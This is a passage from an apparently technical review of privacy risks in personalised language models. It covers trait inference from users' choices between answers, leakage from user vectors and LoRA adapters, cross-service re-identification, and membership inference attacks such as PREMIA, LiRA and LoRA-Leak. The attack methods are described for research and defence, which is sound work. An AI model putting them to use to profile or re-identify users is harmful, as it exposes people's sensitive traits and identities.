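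An early experiment found that everyday chats contained only weak clues about personality. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans exchange 15 messages each with a chatbot running GPT-4. The model then estimated their Big Five personality traits, and the researchers compared its estimates with scores from a standard questionnaire. The average correlation was 0.443 when the chatbot was instructed to assess the user covertly, 0.218 when it was just getting to know the user, and 0.117 when it acted as an ordinary assistant. Based on the squared correlations, the estimates captured about 20% of the differences between people with covert questioning and little more than 1% in ordinary use. Users were no less satisfied with the chatbot that covertly assessed them than with the one that was getting to know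 them.

Longer histories and newer models reveal more. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) recorded two weeks of chatbot use by 38 American college students, who averaged 90 queries each. Two models then described each student's political views. The students judged 71% of GPT 4.1 Mini's descriptions and 45% of Claude Sonnet 4's to be at least somewhat accurate. Monteiro and colleagues drew a wider range of inferences from people's ChatGPT histories, and the users rated 77% of those inferences as accurate. Both studies asked users whether a description fit them, which is an easier test than predicting a questionnaire score.

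Language models also frequently infer demographics from questions that contain no demographic clues. *DAIQ* (2025) found this in tests of 18 models, which usually guessed socially dominant groups. In a population where those groups are large, such guesses will often be right even though no information leaked from the user.

### The missing test on chatbot comparisons

No published study seems to have tested how accurately religion, health or politics can be inferred from someone's choices between chatbot answers alone. PRISM could support such a test, since it links ratings to participants' religion and ethnicity. But participants also wrote their own prompts, and a prompt about fasting during Ramadan, for example, strongly suggests the person's religion before they choose an answer. A fair test would first predict the trait from the prompts and then measure how much the choices improve the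 prediction.

The nearest evidence is on whether such choices carry a detectable individual signal at all. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each user vector into a part common to everyone and a personal deviation. They fitted this model to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a dataset of choices between chatbot answers made by people in five countries. On Community Alignment, removing every personal deviation changed accuracy on new choices by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Personal deviations did not improve accuracy even for users with more than 200 comparisons.

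The method can find individual preferences when they are strong. In a simulated population with planted tastes, a user's own vector predicted choices 40 percentage points better than another user's vector did. A preference planted in the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. Eldagla and colleagues caution that weaker preferences, or preferences that their model cannot express, could still be present. They also found a formatting error in LoRe's released code that made rejected answers recognisable from stray brackets and quotation marks. Correcting it cut LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to 59%, so the original scores are not evidence that the choices contained an individual signal.

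Verhoeven and colleagues found that facts about users were related to what reward models memorised in the same two datasets. These facts explained only a little of the memorisation in PRISM, but they were the second most important group of variables in Community Alignment, mainly because the models were much worse at predicting unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these people had joined in a second wave of recruitment, so the models may have been responding to something else about that wave. Either way, predicting a group's choices badly is not the same as identifying its members.

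A person's choices can also be summarized as rules in plain language. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to suggest rules that might explain each of a set of choices, merged similar rules, and kept those that best reproduced the original choices. From 30 artificial comparisons, the method recovered rules close to the ones used to create them, such as preferring cats to dogs. They also applied it to individual users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, and to demographic groups in PRISM. They did not try to infer traits, but a provider could use the same procedure to list a person's criteria, and a rule about religious or political content could suggest a sensitive trait with little interpretation.

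### Traits that don't help to predict choices

People's choices can reveal a demographic trait even when the trait hardly affects those choices. In the Bayes example, 51% of all choices are the telling answer. Non-holders give that answer half the time and holders give it more often, so a model that predicts it for everyone is right 51% of the time, and knowing who holds the trait doesn't improve its accuracy. Yet 200 independent choices raise the estimated probability that a typical holder has the trait from 10% to 86%. For the same reason, the lack of any gain from personal deviations in PRISM and Community Alignment does not rule out trait inference.

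This asymmetry also appears in real movement data. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) reports that people's income can be recovered from their accumulated movements, but telling a model their income adds little to its predictions of where they will go next. Past behaviour was far more useful for predicting this.

Demographics also do little to help predict judgements about text. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), training language models with annotators' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of individual ratings, but training on each annotator's own past ratings improved them by a relatively large margin. In PRISM-X, chatbots prompted with only a user's demographics gave answers that were rated poorly.

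A developer who wants better personalisation therefore has little reason to collect these four attributes. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), which modelled 5,002 annotators individually, notes that learning more about annotators can be irrelevant to the task and can violate their privacy. But the past ratings that do improve personalisation can also be used to infer traits, so leaving demographics out of a system does not stop anyone from inferring them.

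### Weak correlations, rare traits and untypical people

Most of the correlations are weak. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis in which digital traces correlated with the Big Five traits at between 0.29 and 0.40. Even a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the differences between people in a trait, which is too little to infer any one person's traits with confidence.

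The correlations are weak partly because people's questionnaire scores change when they take the same test twice. Kosinski and colleagues predicted openness with a correlation of 0.43, while scores from two sittings of the test correlated at only 0.50. Even a weak correlation is useful to someone choosing among many people. With a correlation of 0.40 and normally distributed scores, the 10% of users with the highest predicted extraversion would average about 0.7 standard deviations above the population mean, which may be enough for an advertiser looking for receptive customers.

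Rare traits pose a more serious problem for an attacker. The 88% for gay and straight men is the accuracy of telling which is which when given one man from each group, but gay men made up only 4.3% of the men whose orientation was known. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that flags 80% of gay men also flags about 20% of straight men. Out of 1,000 men, it would flag about 34 who are gay and 194 who are straight, so only 15% of the flags would be right. Raising the cut-off would reduce the false flags but miss more gay men.

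The same thing happens in the Bayes example after 50 choices. If an observer flags everyone who gave the telling answer at least 30 times, then out of 1,000 people, the observer flags 56 of the 100 people with the trait and 91 of the 900 without it. Most of the flags are wrong, and all of them fall on people whose choices resemble the group's.

Inferring sensitive traits can still cause harm, even though base rates limit what an honest observer can conclude. A 15% chance is more than three times the starting rate, and an employer or a hostile government might act on it. Kosinski and colleagues warn that even an incorrect prediction could endanger someone's freedom or life. Their example is a shop that sends offers for maternity products to an unmarried woman whose family would not accept a pregnancy.

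The ecological fallacy, mistaking a group average for a fact about each member, causes errors both in predicting choices from a trait and in inferring the trait from choices. If members of a religion prefer a certain answer 60% of the time, it is still hard to predict what one member will choose. Inferring the trait from choices is sound in principle if the rates are right and the observer keeps the result as a probability. Errors arise when a system stores "probably religious" as "religious", or applies rates learned from one country to people in another. The most private member of a group may also go undetected by choosing like everyone else, and an outsider with unusual tastes may be labeled a member.

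### Which inferences users accept

Monteiro and colleagues had eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States upload their chat histories to a tool that listed what a language model could infer about them, with links to the messages behind each inference. The participants rated 215 inferences on five-point scales and then discussed who should have access to them.

The 18 users' most common reaction was curiosity. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, although 14 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort with intrusive inferences averaged 3.17 when users had expected them and 1.74 when they were surprising. Inferences from comparisons might well be both intrusive and surprising, since a person who only clicked on the better answer has typed nothing that would explain the conclusion.

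Comfort also depended on who would use the inference and why. It averaged 3.75 when the chatbot's provider would use it to improve later conversations, 2.58 when advertisers would use it to target ads, and 2.34 when outside tools would use it to act on the user's behalf. Participants were most protective of inferences about their relationships and most comfortable with those about their interests. Even among the 166 accurate inferences, participants thought 23 were not worth the system having.

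Participants wanted to correct false inferences, keep some true ones from being shared beyond the provider, and let others expire when a task ended. The sample was small, young and familiar with AI, and everyone had agreed to share a chat history, so people with stronger objections may have declined to take part. The inferences came from text, and the tool only approximated what a commercial provider might infer.

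Kirk and colleagues found a related preference in the much larger PRISM-X group. Participants viewed personalisation that asks people for judgements or stated preferences more favourably than personalisation that draws on their demographics, chat history or psychological profile. Comparing two answers is a judgement of the kind they favoured, but a provider can later use the comparison to infer a trait that the user would not have chosen to share.

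## What personalised weights and answers reveal

A provider could delete a person's comparisons as soon as it has fitted a user vector to them. This would remove the prompts and the exact record of choices, but the vector would still predict how the person would choose, so anyone who obtained it could draw many of the same conclusions about the person. Adapters pose a similar problem, and personalised answers can reach people who never see the weights.

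### Simulating a person's choices

Anyone who has a user's vector and the shared features can predict that user's response to any question. They write a prompt and two answers, compute each answer's features, and sum them using the vector as weights. In the earlier example, the vector (0.8, −0.2, 1.5) gave an 87% chance that the user would pick the answer with religious framing. The same calculation works for answers about abortion, fasting or vaccination, so anyone with the vector can predict the user's answers to a questionnaire without the user knowing.

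Keeping the vector secret doesn't help if the service returns exact scores. The difference between two answers' scores gives one linear equation in the vector's entries. With three features, the score differences for three pairs of answers determine all three entries, provided that no pair's feature difference is a linear combination of the other two.

Lengthening a simulated questionnaire adds no evidence beyond what the vector already contains. In the Bayes example, 200 real choices raised the estimated probability of a trait from 10% to 86%. If a vector was fitted to 15 comparisons, 200 choices simulated from it can't support a stronger conclusion than those 15 comparisons do. Predictions on topics the person never rated are extrapolations.

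A thief trying to simulate real users may gain nothing from their personal vectors. Eldagla and colleagues fitted vectors for 60 new users of Community Alignment. With five comparisons each, the vectors predicted 65.4% of the users' other choices, while the weights common to the whole population predicted 66.6%. With 50 comparisons, the personal vectors reached 66.1%.

Opposite tastes are much easier to detect. Eldagla and colleagues planted opposing tastes in two groups of users in the PRISM data, with about 15 comparisons per person. The fitted vectors indicated the correct group 99% of the time, compared with 47% to 56% without planted tastes. The planted taste was strong, and few real traits divide people's choices so clearly.

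### Scrambling the coordinates

A developer might try to hide what a vector means by scrambling its numbers. Take the example again and replace the brevity feature φ₁ and the religion feature φ₃ with their sum, φ₁ + φ₃, and their difference, φ₃ − φ₁. To keep the rewards the same, the vector must change from (0.8, −0.2, 1.5) to (1.15, −0.2, 0.35). The telltale 1.5 has disappeared. But the feature differences between the two answers are now (1.5, 0, 0.5), and the reward gap is

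1.15 × 1.5 + (−0.2) × 0 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 1.9,

exactly as before, so the prediction is still 87%.

Eldagla and colleagues give the general argument. If V is the matrix of shared features and w is the user vector, rewards depend only on the product Vw. Any invertible matrix R, such as a rotation, can scramble both by replacing V with VR and w with R⁻¹w, but the rewards stay the same because (VR)(R⁻¹w) = Vw. Anyone who holds both the scrambled features and the scrambled vector can therefore make the same predictions, so scrambling gives no protection against the provider, an insider, or a thief who copies both.

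The argument also limits what a single number in the vector can mean. Lee and colleagues describe each shared feature as scoring a distinct style, such as conciseness or formality, which would let someone read the vector as a profile. But if the weights can take any value, infinitely many sets of features fit the training data equally well, and only some of them can be labelled this clearly. The labels of LoRe's features should be more stable, because most scrambles would break the restrictions that Bose and colleagues place on its weights.

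Scrambling is more of an obstacle to someone who has only the vectors. They need labelled examples, such as the vectors of other users whose religion they already know. With these, they can train a classifier directly on the scrambled vectors if the provider scrambled every vector in the same way, since any linear rule that separated two groups before the scrambling has an exact equivalent afterwards. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) cites several studies in which recommender systems' user representations leaked private attributes.

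Labels may not always be necessary. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a method that translates between the numerical representations of two text encoders without any pairs of matching examples. In two of the tests, translated representations were correctly matched to their counterparts 95% and 99% of the time. An attacker with labelled user vectors from one service might similarly try to align them with unlabelled vectors from another. But text representations contain hundreds of numbers, and a user vector with only a few may not have enough structure to align.

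### Faces in image adapters

An adapter has the same ambiguity as a user vector. LoRA stores an adapter as two matrices, B and A, and replacing them with BG and G⁻¹A leaves their product unchanged for any invertible matrix G. Two adapter files can therefore contain completely different numbers but have the same effect on the model. A classifier trained on the raw numbers may learn arbitrary details of the factorisation instead of what the adapter does.

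In *Learning on LoRAs*, Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) built classifiers that ignore the ambiguity. They trained 3,900 adapters for an image generator, each on 21 photographs of one celebrity, and tried to predict five yes-or-no attributes of the celebrity from the weights alone. A network that gives the same output for every equivalent pair of matrices was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an ordinary network that read the raw numbers. The ordinary network's errors on training and test data were almost identical, which suggests that it learned little more than how common each attribute was.

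The attack doesn't need a specialised network. An ordinary network given the product BA reached 89.1% accuracy. Classifiers trained on adapters of one size also worked on most other sizes.

*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) removed the ambiguity before any learning. It converted each update into a standard list of input directions, output directions and strengths, which is the same for all equivalent pairs apart from technicalities such as signs. For face attributes, its classifier ranked 89.6% of pairs correctly, by the measure used above for Facebook Likes. But its macro-F1, a score that gives rare attributes as much weight as common ones, was only 50 out of 100, so it did not label every attribute reliably.

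Some attributes correspond to a single direction in the weights. Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapters as Data*, used a public collection of about 65,000 adapters, each trained to reproduce one of 9,256 synthetic faces. Moving an adapter's weights along a fitted direction gradually made the generated person bald while leaving the rest of the face much the same. Directions for sex and eyeglasses also worked well, but the one for an oval face had almost no visible effect. The collection has a median of six adapters per face, and the researchers didn't keep each face's adapters together when splitting the data into training and test sets, so the scores may partly reflect faces the method had already seen.

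These results apply only partly to reward models. An image adapter learns to reproduce a face, so it must store the person's sex and whether they wear eyeglasses. But an adapter fitted to someone's choices between answers has to store their religion only to the extent that it affects those choices.

### Domains in language-model adapters

Attacks on the weights of language-model adapters have been much less accurate. Putterman and colleagues trained 2,000 adapters on random selections from 19 sources of exam questions, and their best classifier correctly predicted whether an adapter had been trained on a given source only 62.5% of the time. Han and colleagues' share of correctly ranked pairs fell to 61.3% when the attributes were the emotion categories in an adapter's training text.

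*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) compared inspecting an adapter's weights with two other ways of examining it. Rane trained 36 adapters for a small language model, two on each of 18 public datasets from five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and stories. Rane then tested whether a classifier could identify an adapter's domain after training only on adapters from other datasets.

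The classifier used one of three kinds of evidence: 48 summary statistics of the weights, the adapted model's activations (its internal numbers while processing text), or its answers. To collect the activations and answers, Rane gave each adapted model 200 neutral prompts, such as a request to describe its morning routine.

| Evidence | Domain identified | 95% interval | Dataset identified |
|---|---|---|---|
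| Weights | 42% | 19% to 64% | 100% |
| Activations | 61% | 42% to 81% | 100% |
| Answers | 64% | 42% to 86% | 94% |
| Guessing | 20% | – | 6% |

The interval for the weights is wide because the 36 results amount to little more than 18 independent ones. The two adapters for each dataset learned from the same sample of text, so they tend to be classified correctly or incorrectly together. Rane allowed for this by resampling whole datasets when calculating the interval. The interval includes 20%, so the result for weights could be due to chance, but the results for activations and answers are unlikely to be.

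Rane had expected the weights to reveal the most. A likely reason they didn't is that the summary statistics recorded the size of each change to the model but not its direction, so a better analysis of the weights might recover more. The classifier was 64% accurate on the answers whether it was given the model's probabilities or only the text. Restricting access to an adapter's file would therefore not have hidden its domain from someone who could talk to the model.

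Identifying the exact dataset was a different task, because the classifier had already seen another adapter from the same dataset. It remained at least 98% accurate when Rane added a third adapter per dataset, trained on a new sample of the text. Rane concludes that the fingerprint reflects the general character of the dataset rather than the particular examples sampled.

Rane tested adapters trained on different domains rather than on different people, and domains such as medicine and computer code differ far more than two users of the same chatbot usually do. Each adapter also learned from about 1.5 million tokens, while a reward model may have only a few dozen comparisons from a person. The study is therefore better evidence that an adapter can reveal what someone talks about, such as an illness, than that it can reveal a trait expressed only through choices.

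Adapters trained for individual users also have much in common, which could make them easier to compare. To check how much of the overlap described earlier comes from the users themselves, Sui and colleagues shuffled the training records among made-up users, trained new adapters, and extracted 32 common directions from them. These directions captured 38% to 54% of the squared size of real users' updates, compared with 54% to 68% for directions learned from real users.

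Much of the common structure therefore comes from the task, but keeping each person's records together adds 14 to 21 percentage points. Someone with a collection of adapters could learn the common directions and describe each new adapter by its position along them. A classifier could learn from this much shorter list of numbers with fewer labelled examples. Sui and colleagues did not try to infer traits or match adapters to people.

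### Matching two profiles to one person

An attacker may want to know who somebody is rather than what they are like. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) separates this into two steps, linking and re-identification, which apply equally to user vectors. Linking shows that two records belong to the same person, while re-identification also requires a name for one of them.

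Suppose a man uses a writing assistant at work under his own name, and at home uses another company's chatbot anonymously to talk about leaving his faith. Both companies use the same shared features, and both sets of user vectors leak. A thief uses the anonymous vector to predict its owner's choices on a long list of comparisons, then looks for the named vector whose predictions agree best. The match attaches the man's name to the anonymous account and everything stored with it, even if neither vector reveals his religion.

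A simplified calculation shows roughly how much data this takes. Suppose the thief has people's actual choices on the same list of questions from both services. Suppose also that people repeat 68% of their choices, as the ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did, and that two strangers agree on half of theirs. With 50 comparisons, the right person would typically match on 34, but about 7,700 out of a million strangers would match on at least as many. With 200 comparisons, the right person would typically match on about 136, and usually none of the million strangers would match on that many.

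Heavy users do produce that much data. The 200 Community Alignment users in Eldagla and colleagues' main sample had a median of 225 comparisons each. But matching is harder in practice because strangers share many tastes and so agree more than half the time. A vector can make matching easier by averaging out some of a person's inconsistency, and people with unusual tastes stand out from the start.

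Eldagla and colleagues came closest to testing this on user vectors. They created artificial users with known tastes, estimated each user's vector from their choices, and checked whether the estimate was closer to that user's true vector than to any other user's. About half of the estimates were closer to another user's true vector, even though the researchers had designed the users to differ.

Comparing the raw numbers in two vectors can also miss a match. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 real users into two halves and fitted the shared preferences of each half separately. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.37, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, but the scores computed from them for new answers had a correlation of 0.92. An attacker would therefore do better to compare what the vectors predict, and a privacy test that compares only the raw numbers could make matching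 look harder than it is.

*Encoded but Exposed* cites early research showing that even a few ratings are often distinctive enough to re-identify someone in an anonymised dataset. Ratings of named films are easier to compare across services than choices between newly written answers, but shared features put those choices on a common scale too.

One defence is to make users' vectors harder to tell apart. In *Personalized Language Model Learning on Text Data Without User Identifiers* (2025), each phone sends a vector drawn at random from a distribution fitted to its user. All the phones start from the same distribution and make only small adjustments to it, so the distributions overlap and an observer can't easily link a vector to one person. The overlap also limits personalisation, probably most for people with the most unusual preferences.

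### What readers can infer from the answers

Personalised answers can reveal the reward model that shaped them. Standard RLHF aims for a model that writes each answer with a probability proportional to

π(answer) × exp(λ · r(answer)),

where π is the original model's probability and λ again sets how strongly the reward r counts. If the original model was equally likely to write answers A and B, and λ is 1, then the personalised model picks A over B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). This is the Bradley-Terry formula for the person's own choice. Reading one of the answers is then as informative as watching the person choose once between A and B.

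Real systems reveal less about their users when personalisation is weak. Rezk and colleagues found that personalised rewards often had little effect on the generated text, and an answer that would be the same for any user reveals nothing about the one who received it. If a safeguard leaves the answers strongly personalised, a reader can still learn about the user from them.

The best measurements come from assistants that read facts about the user in their prompt. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the memories of invented users, including records that pointed to a sensitive trait such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or financial trouble. The models then answered routine messages from third parties, such as one about a hotel booking. A second language model read only the message and the reply and made three guesses at the trait. The study counted only tasks that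 the assistant could complete without using the sensitive records, and subtracted the rate of correct guesses when those records were missing.

When told to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash named the trait in fewer than 1% of cases. The reader could still infer it from at least one of five replies in 25% of cases for GPT-6.1-Sol and 16% for each of the other two. For example, a model might ask for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies without mentioning diabetes. The privacy instruction lowered the inference rate for GPT-6.1-Sol from 41% to 25% and barely affected how well the models completed their tasks.

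A model's answers can contain clues about a user that an ordinary reader would not notice. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on one model's routine answers to detect facts in a user's stored memories, such as health conditions. Its rate of correct detections exceeded its rate of false alarms by 32 percentage points, compared with 6 points for a general-purpose language model judging the same answers. Length, formatting and style can all vary with what the model has been told, so checking only for revealing statements will miss part of the leak.

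Both experiments put explicit facts in the prompt, whereas a user vector contains only weights on features of answers, so it can't reveal a diagnosis that never affected the person's preferences. But the vector influences every answer the person receives. Someone who reads many of these answers, such as a colleague or a partner who shares the device, can combine weak clues from them, as an observer of the person's choices can.

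### How EU law classifies traits, vectors and adapters

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers any information about an identifiable person, so a user vector or adapter stored with an account is personal data even if nobody can say what its numbers mean. Stricter rules apply to special categories of data, including health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. In 2022, the Court of Justice held in case C-184/20 that these rules also cover data that reveal such a trait indirectly, as when a partner's name discloses someone's sexual orientation. A provider that records an inferred religion is therefore handling special-category data, but it is less clear whether a vector counts before anyone has drawn the inference. Under the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data,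 directly or through queries, is insignificant. The Board gives a model tuned to imitate one person's voice as an example that would not qualify, and an adapter fitted to one person's preferences looks similar. In September 2025, the Court added in case C-413/23 P that data stripped of names can be personal for an organisation able to identify the people but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of doing so. The legal status of a leaked or shared vector can therefore depend on how easily its new holder could match it to a name.

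## Detecting whether a person's feedback was used in training

A model can also reveal whose feedback was used to train it, even if it reveals nothing else about them. If a clinic tunes a chatbot on its patients' ratings, anyone who can show that a particular person's ratings were used learns that the person is a patient there.

### One record or one person

Membership inference can test whether a model was trained on a particular preference record or on any data from a particular person. To test for a record, an attacker must already have the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but testing for a person doesn't require any of the training records. In *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023), the attacker has only samples from the person that the developer never trained on, such as a few emails.

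Learning that someone took part in training reveals sensitive information when the participants share a sensitive trait. Kandpal and colleagues give the example of a model tuned only on data from people with a rare disease. By contrast, learning that someone is one of the millions who have rated a popular chatbot's answers reveals almost nothing.

An attacker who tests whether a record was used in training already knows its contents, so a positive result reveals only that it was used. That can still matter if the record comes from a confidential conversation. Users sometimes want to run the test themselves, to find out whether a provider trained on feedback it had promised to leave out.

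### Comparing a model with a reference

Training on a text usually makes the model assign it a higher probability. But a high probability alone proves little, because generic text is probable anyway and unusual text can stay improbable even after training. Most tests therefore compare the model with a reference model that never saw the data, often the public model that the developer started from. Kandpal and colleagues calculate

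score = the average of log(p(x) / p_ref(x)) over the person's samples x,

where p is the tuned model's probability for a sample and p_ref is the reference model's. They flag a person as a participant if the score exceeds a threshold.

A preference record contains two answers, so it needs a different score. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, introduced an early test for such records, called PREMIA, which uses

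score = π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) − π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected),

where π and π_ref are the two models' probabilities for an answer. If tuning made the chosen answer 1.5 times as likely and the rejected one 0.8 times as likely, the score is 0.7. If it made both 1.1 times as likely, the score is 0. Swapping the answers reverses the sign, so someone who knows the prompt and both answers but not the choice could use the score to guess the choice.

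Researchers usually report a test's AUROC, the measure used above for Facebook Likes. Here it is the share of pairs of one member and one non-member that the test ranks correctly, so random guessing scores 0.5.

### Why direct preference optimisation leaks more

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method behind the tuned PRISM-X models, directly raises the probability of each recorded choice relative to the rejected answer. PREMIA measures almost exactly this increase. In ordinary RLHF, which usually uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the language model learns only from the reward model's scores for newly written answers, not by imitating the recorded ones.

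Feng and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using programming questions from Stack Exchange and treating the answer with more votes as the preferred one. PREMIA's AUROC was 0.93 after DPO and 0.52 after PPO. The PPO model was more private in this test, and its answers also received a higher average reward.

DPO leaked much less when the preference was simple. On film reviews where the preferred text was always the more positive one, the AUROC for the same model was only 0.56. The model could tell preferred from rejected reviews with over 90% accuracy after training on a fifth of the data, so learning the preference required little memorisation of particular pairs. Similarly, training on a person's consistent taste for short answers might reveal less about any one choice than training on idiosyncratic judgements would.

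Research on memorised text has found a similar pattern. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) counted how often a model reproduced a training example almost word for word when a control model did not. Two Gemma models trained with a method closely related to DPO reproduced 18.2% and 19.5% of one set of synthetic code examples. A Gemini model reproduced 0.9% when the examples were used to train its reward model instead. Pappu and colleagues suggest that a reward carries too little information to pass on much of the text used to train the reward model. However, the comparison used different models, and both methods stayed below 1% on another set of examples, which contained invented file paths with people's names.

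These experiments attacked the finished language model, not the reward model. Someone who steals a per-user reward model, or can query its exact scores, is in a position closer to that of someone attacking a DPO-trained model, because fitting the reward model directly widens the gap between the recorded answers' scores. Verhoeven and colleagues' measure of memorisation, described earlier, captures this effect. The near-chance results for PPO are therefore weak evidence that a stolen reward model would hide whether a person's feedback was used.

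An AUROC near 0.5 can also mean that the test measured the wrong thing. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems in two ways. A test based on the probabilities of written solutions had an AUROC of 0.908 after two passes of ordinary fine-tuning on those solutions, but 0.494 after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Yet the reinforcement learning had affected the training problems differently, as accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on 64 of them and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on 64 others.

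Tests that examine what a model writes can detect such differences. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, compared models' answers before and after this kind of training and reached an AUROC of about 0.8. Their test requires checking whether an answer is correct, so it doesn't directly apply to matters of taste. *Leaky Students* (2026) found a similar problem in models that learn from a larger model's feedback on their own writing. Tests on the larger model's private reference answers could miss that they had been used, but the learning models' newly generated text revealed which ones had been.

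### Stronger tests and adapters

The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) is a more thorough test. The tester trains many reference models, some with the disputed record and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles more. According to *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, the best tests of this kind need tens to hundreds of reference models. Training that many large language models is very difficult, but a computer can refit a user vector almost instantly, so the requirement is only a minor obstacle for user vectors.

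In 2026, *Auditing Preference-Based Post-Training of LLMs via Strong Membership Inference Attacks* introduced LiRA-J, a version of LiRA for preference records. It found privacy risks across a range of datasets and model families, and called for testing aligned models with methods designed for preference data.

Even strong tests can be unreliable for individual records. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA lost much of its advantage when developers used standard techniques against overfitting. The records it flagged most confidently also varied from one training run to the next, although its overall ranking of records was more stable.

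Adapters can reveal whether an item was in their training data, even though they contain far fewer trained weights than fully retrained models. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) ran 15 attacks on adapted language models. The adapters were trained on ordinary text, not preference records. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained for three passes over 8,000 to 10,000 items, a conservative setting chosen to limit overfitting, the best attack reached an AUROC of up to 0.775. After ten passes, the best attacks reached an AUROC close to 1.

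Ran and colleagues' attacks worked better when they used the public base model as a reference. On medical exam questions, this raised the best attack's AUROC from 0.689 to 0.775. An adapter doesn't work without its base model and usually comes with the base model's name, so an attacker can easily obtain the right reference. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the adapter during training, reduced the best AUROC by up to 0.154 with little loss of quality.

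An adapter trained on one person's feedback may be more exposed than these, because it has far fewer examples to learn from. Feng and colleagues' theoretical analysis links smaller training sets to higher risk. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (Yang, Liu and Li, 2026) describes an experiment nearer to this scale, on an adapter trained with DPO for only 100 steps. A modified version of PREMIA still reached an average AUROC of 0.804 over three runs, each tested on at most 100 of the comparisons used in training.

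| Test | Model and training data | Target | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREMIA (Feng and colleagues) | Mistral 7B, DPO, Stack Exchange | One preference record | 0.93 |
| The same | Mistral 7B, PPO, Stack Exchange | One preference record | 0.52 |
| The same | Mistral 7B, DPO, film reviews | One preference record | 0.56 |
| Adapted PREMIA (Yang and colleagues) | Gemma 2 2B, DPO, helpfulness and harmlessness choices | One preference record | 0.80 |
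| LoRA-Leak (Ran and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B, news articles | One text | 0.765 |
| The same | Llama 2 7B, chatbot conversations | One text | 0.721 |
| The same | Llama 2 7B, medical exam questions | One text | 0.775 |
| User inference (Kandpal and colleagues) | GPT-Neo 125M, Enron emails | One sender | 0.88 |
| The same | GPT-Neo 125M, news articles | One website | 0.66 |
| The same | GPT-Neo 125M, Reddit comments | One user | 0.56 |

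### Who is easiest to detect

Kandpal and colleagues' three results differ partly because of how much each person contributed. The Enron collection has 136 senders, compared with 5,194 users in the Reddit data. Emails are also more distinctive than comments because they contain names, addresses and signatures. A single fresh email was enough for an AUROC of 0.73.

Kandpal and colleagues derived a limit that combines the two factors. If the models capture their training data perfectly, a person's expected score is at most

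α × χ²,

where α is the person's share of the training data and χ² measures how much their text differs from everyone else's. People who contribute heavily or write unusually can therefore have high scores, while the score of someone who does neither must stay close to zero.

A recognisable phrase can make a contributor easier to detect. Adding the same five-token phrase to every document from a news site raised the average AUROC from 0.63 to 0.69. On Reddit, a ten-token phrase raised it from 0.56 to 0.65. Limiting each contributor's share of the data made detection harder. For news sites with an added phrase, the AUROC fell from 0.77 with 100 documents per site to almost chance with five.

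Stopping training early helped much less. On the news articles, the attack reached 95% of its final AUROC after 5% of training, long before the model stopped improving.

These tests used text, and in preference data a recognisable style would come mainly from the person's prompts. To test using only the person's choices, a tester could check whether a reward model predicts their new choices better than a reference model trained without their data. The difference may be small, since Eldagla and colleagues found that personal deviations hardly improved predictions in real preference data. It should be larger for someone with unusual tastes and hundreds of comparisons. Collecting a few comparisons from each of many raters keeps each rater's share of the data small, and is also better for accuracy according to Barreto and colleagues' error bound.

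### Models trained on one person

If a provider stores an adapter under a user's account, anyone with access to it already knows whose feedback trained it and doesn't need to test whether that person took part. If the adapter leaks without a name, the attacker has to work out whose it is, which is the re-identification problem described above.

Someone may still want to check whether a particular record went into the model, such as one the user had asked the provider to delete. For a user vector, a tester who knows the shared features, the fitting procedure and all the other comparisons can determine this exactly, by fitting the vector with and without the disputed record and seeing which result matches the actual vector. This works because the regression that fits the vector, with the usual penalty on large weights, has only one solution. Few attackers know that much, but an auditor with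 access to the provider's systems could use this method to check a deletion. Differential privacy, the subject of the next section, limits what even such a well-informed tester can learn.

The shared features may also reveal whether someone's feedback was used in training, because they were learned from many people's choices. A test could in principle find traces of an unusual or prolific rater among those who supplied the original comparisons. Anyone who joined after the developer froze the features had no influence on them, so the test would have no trace of that person to find.

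### Testing a provider's privacy claims

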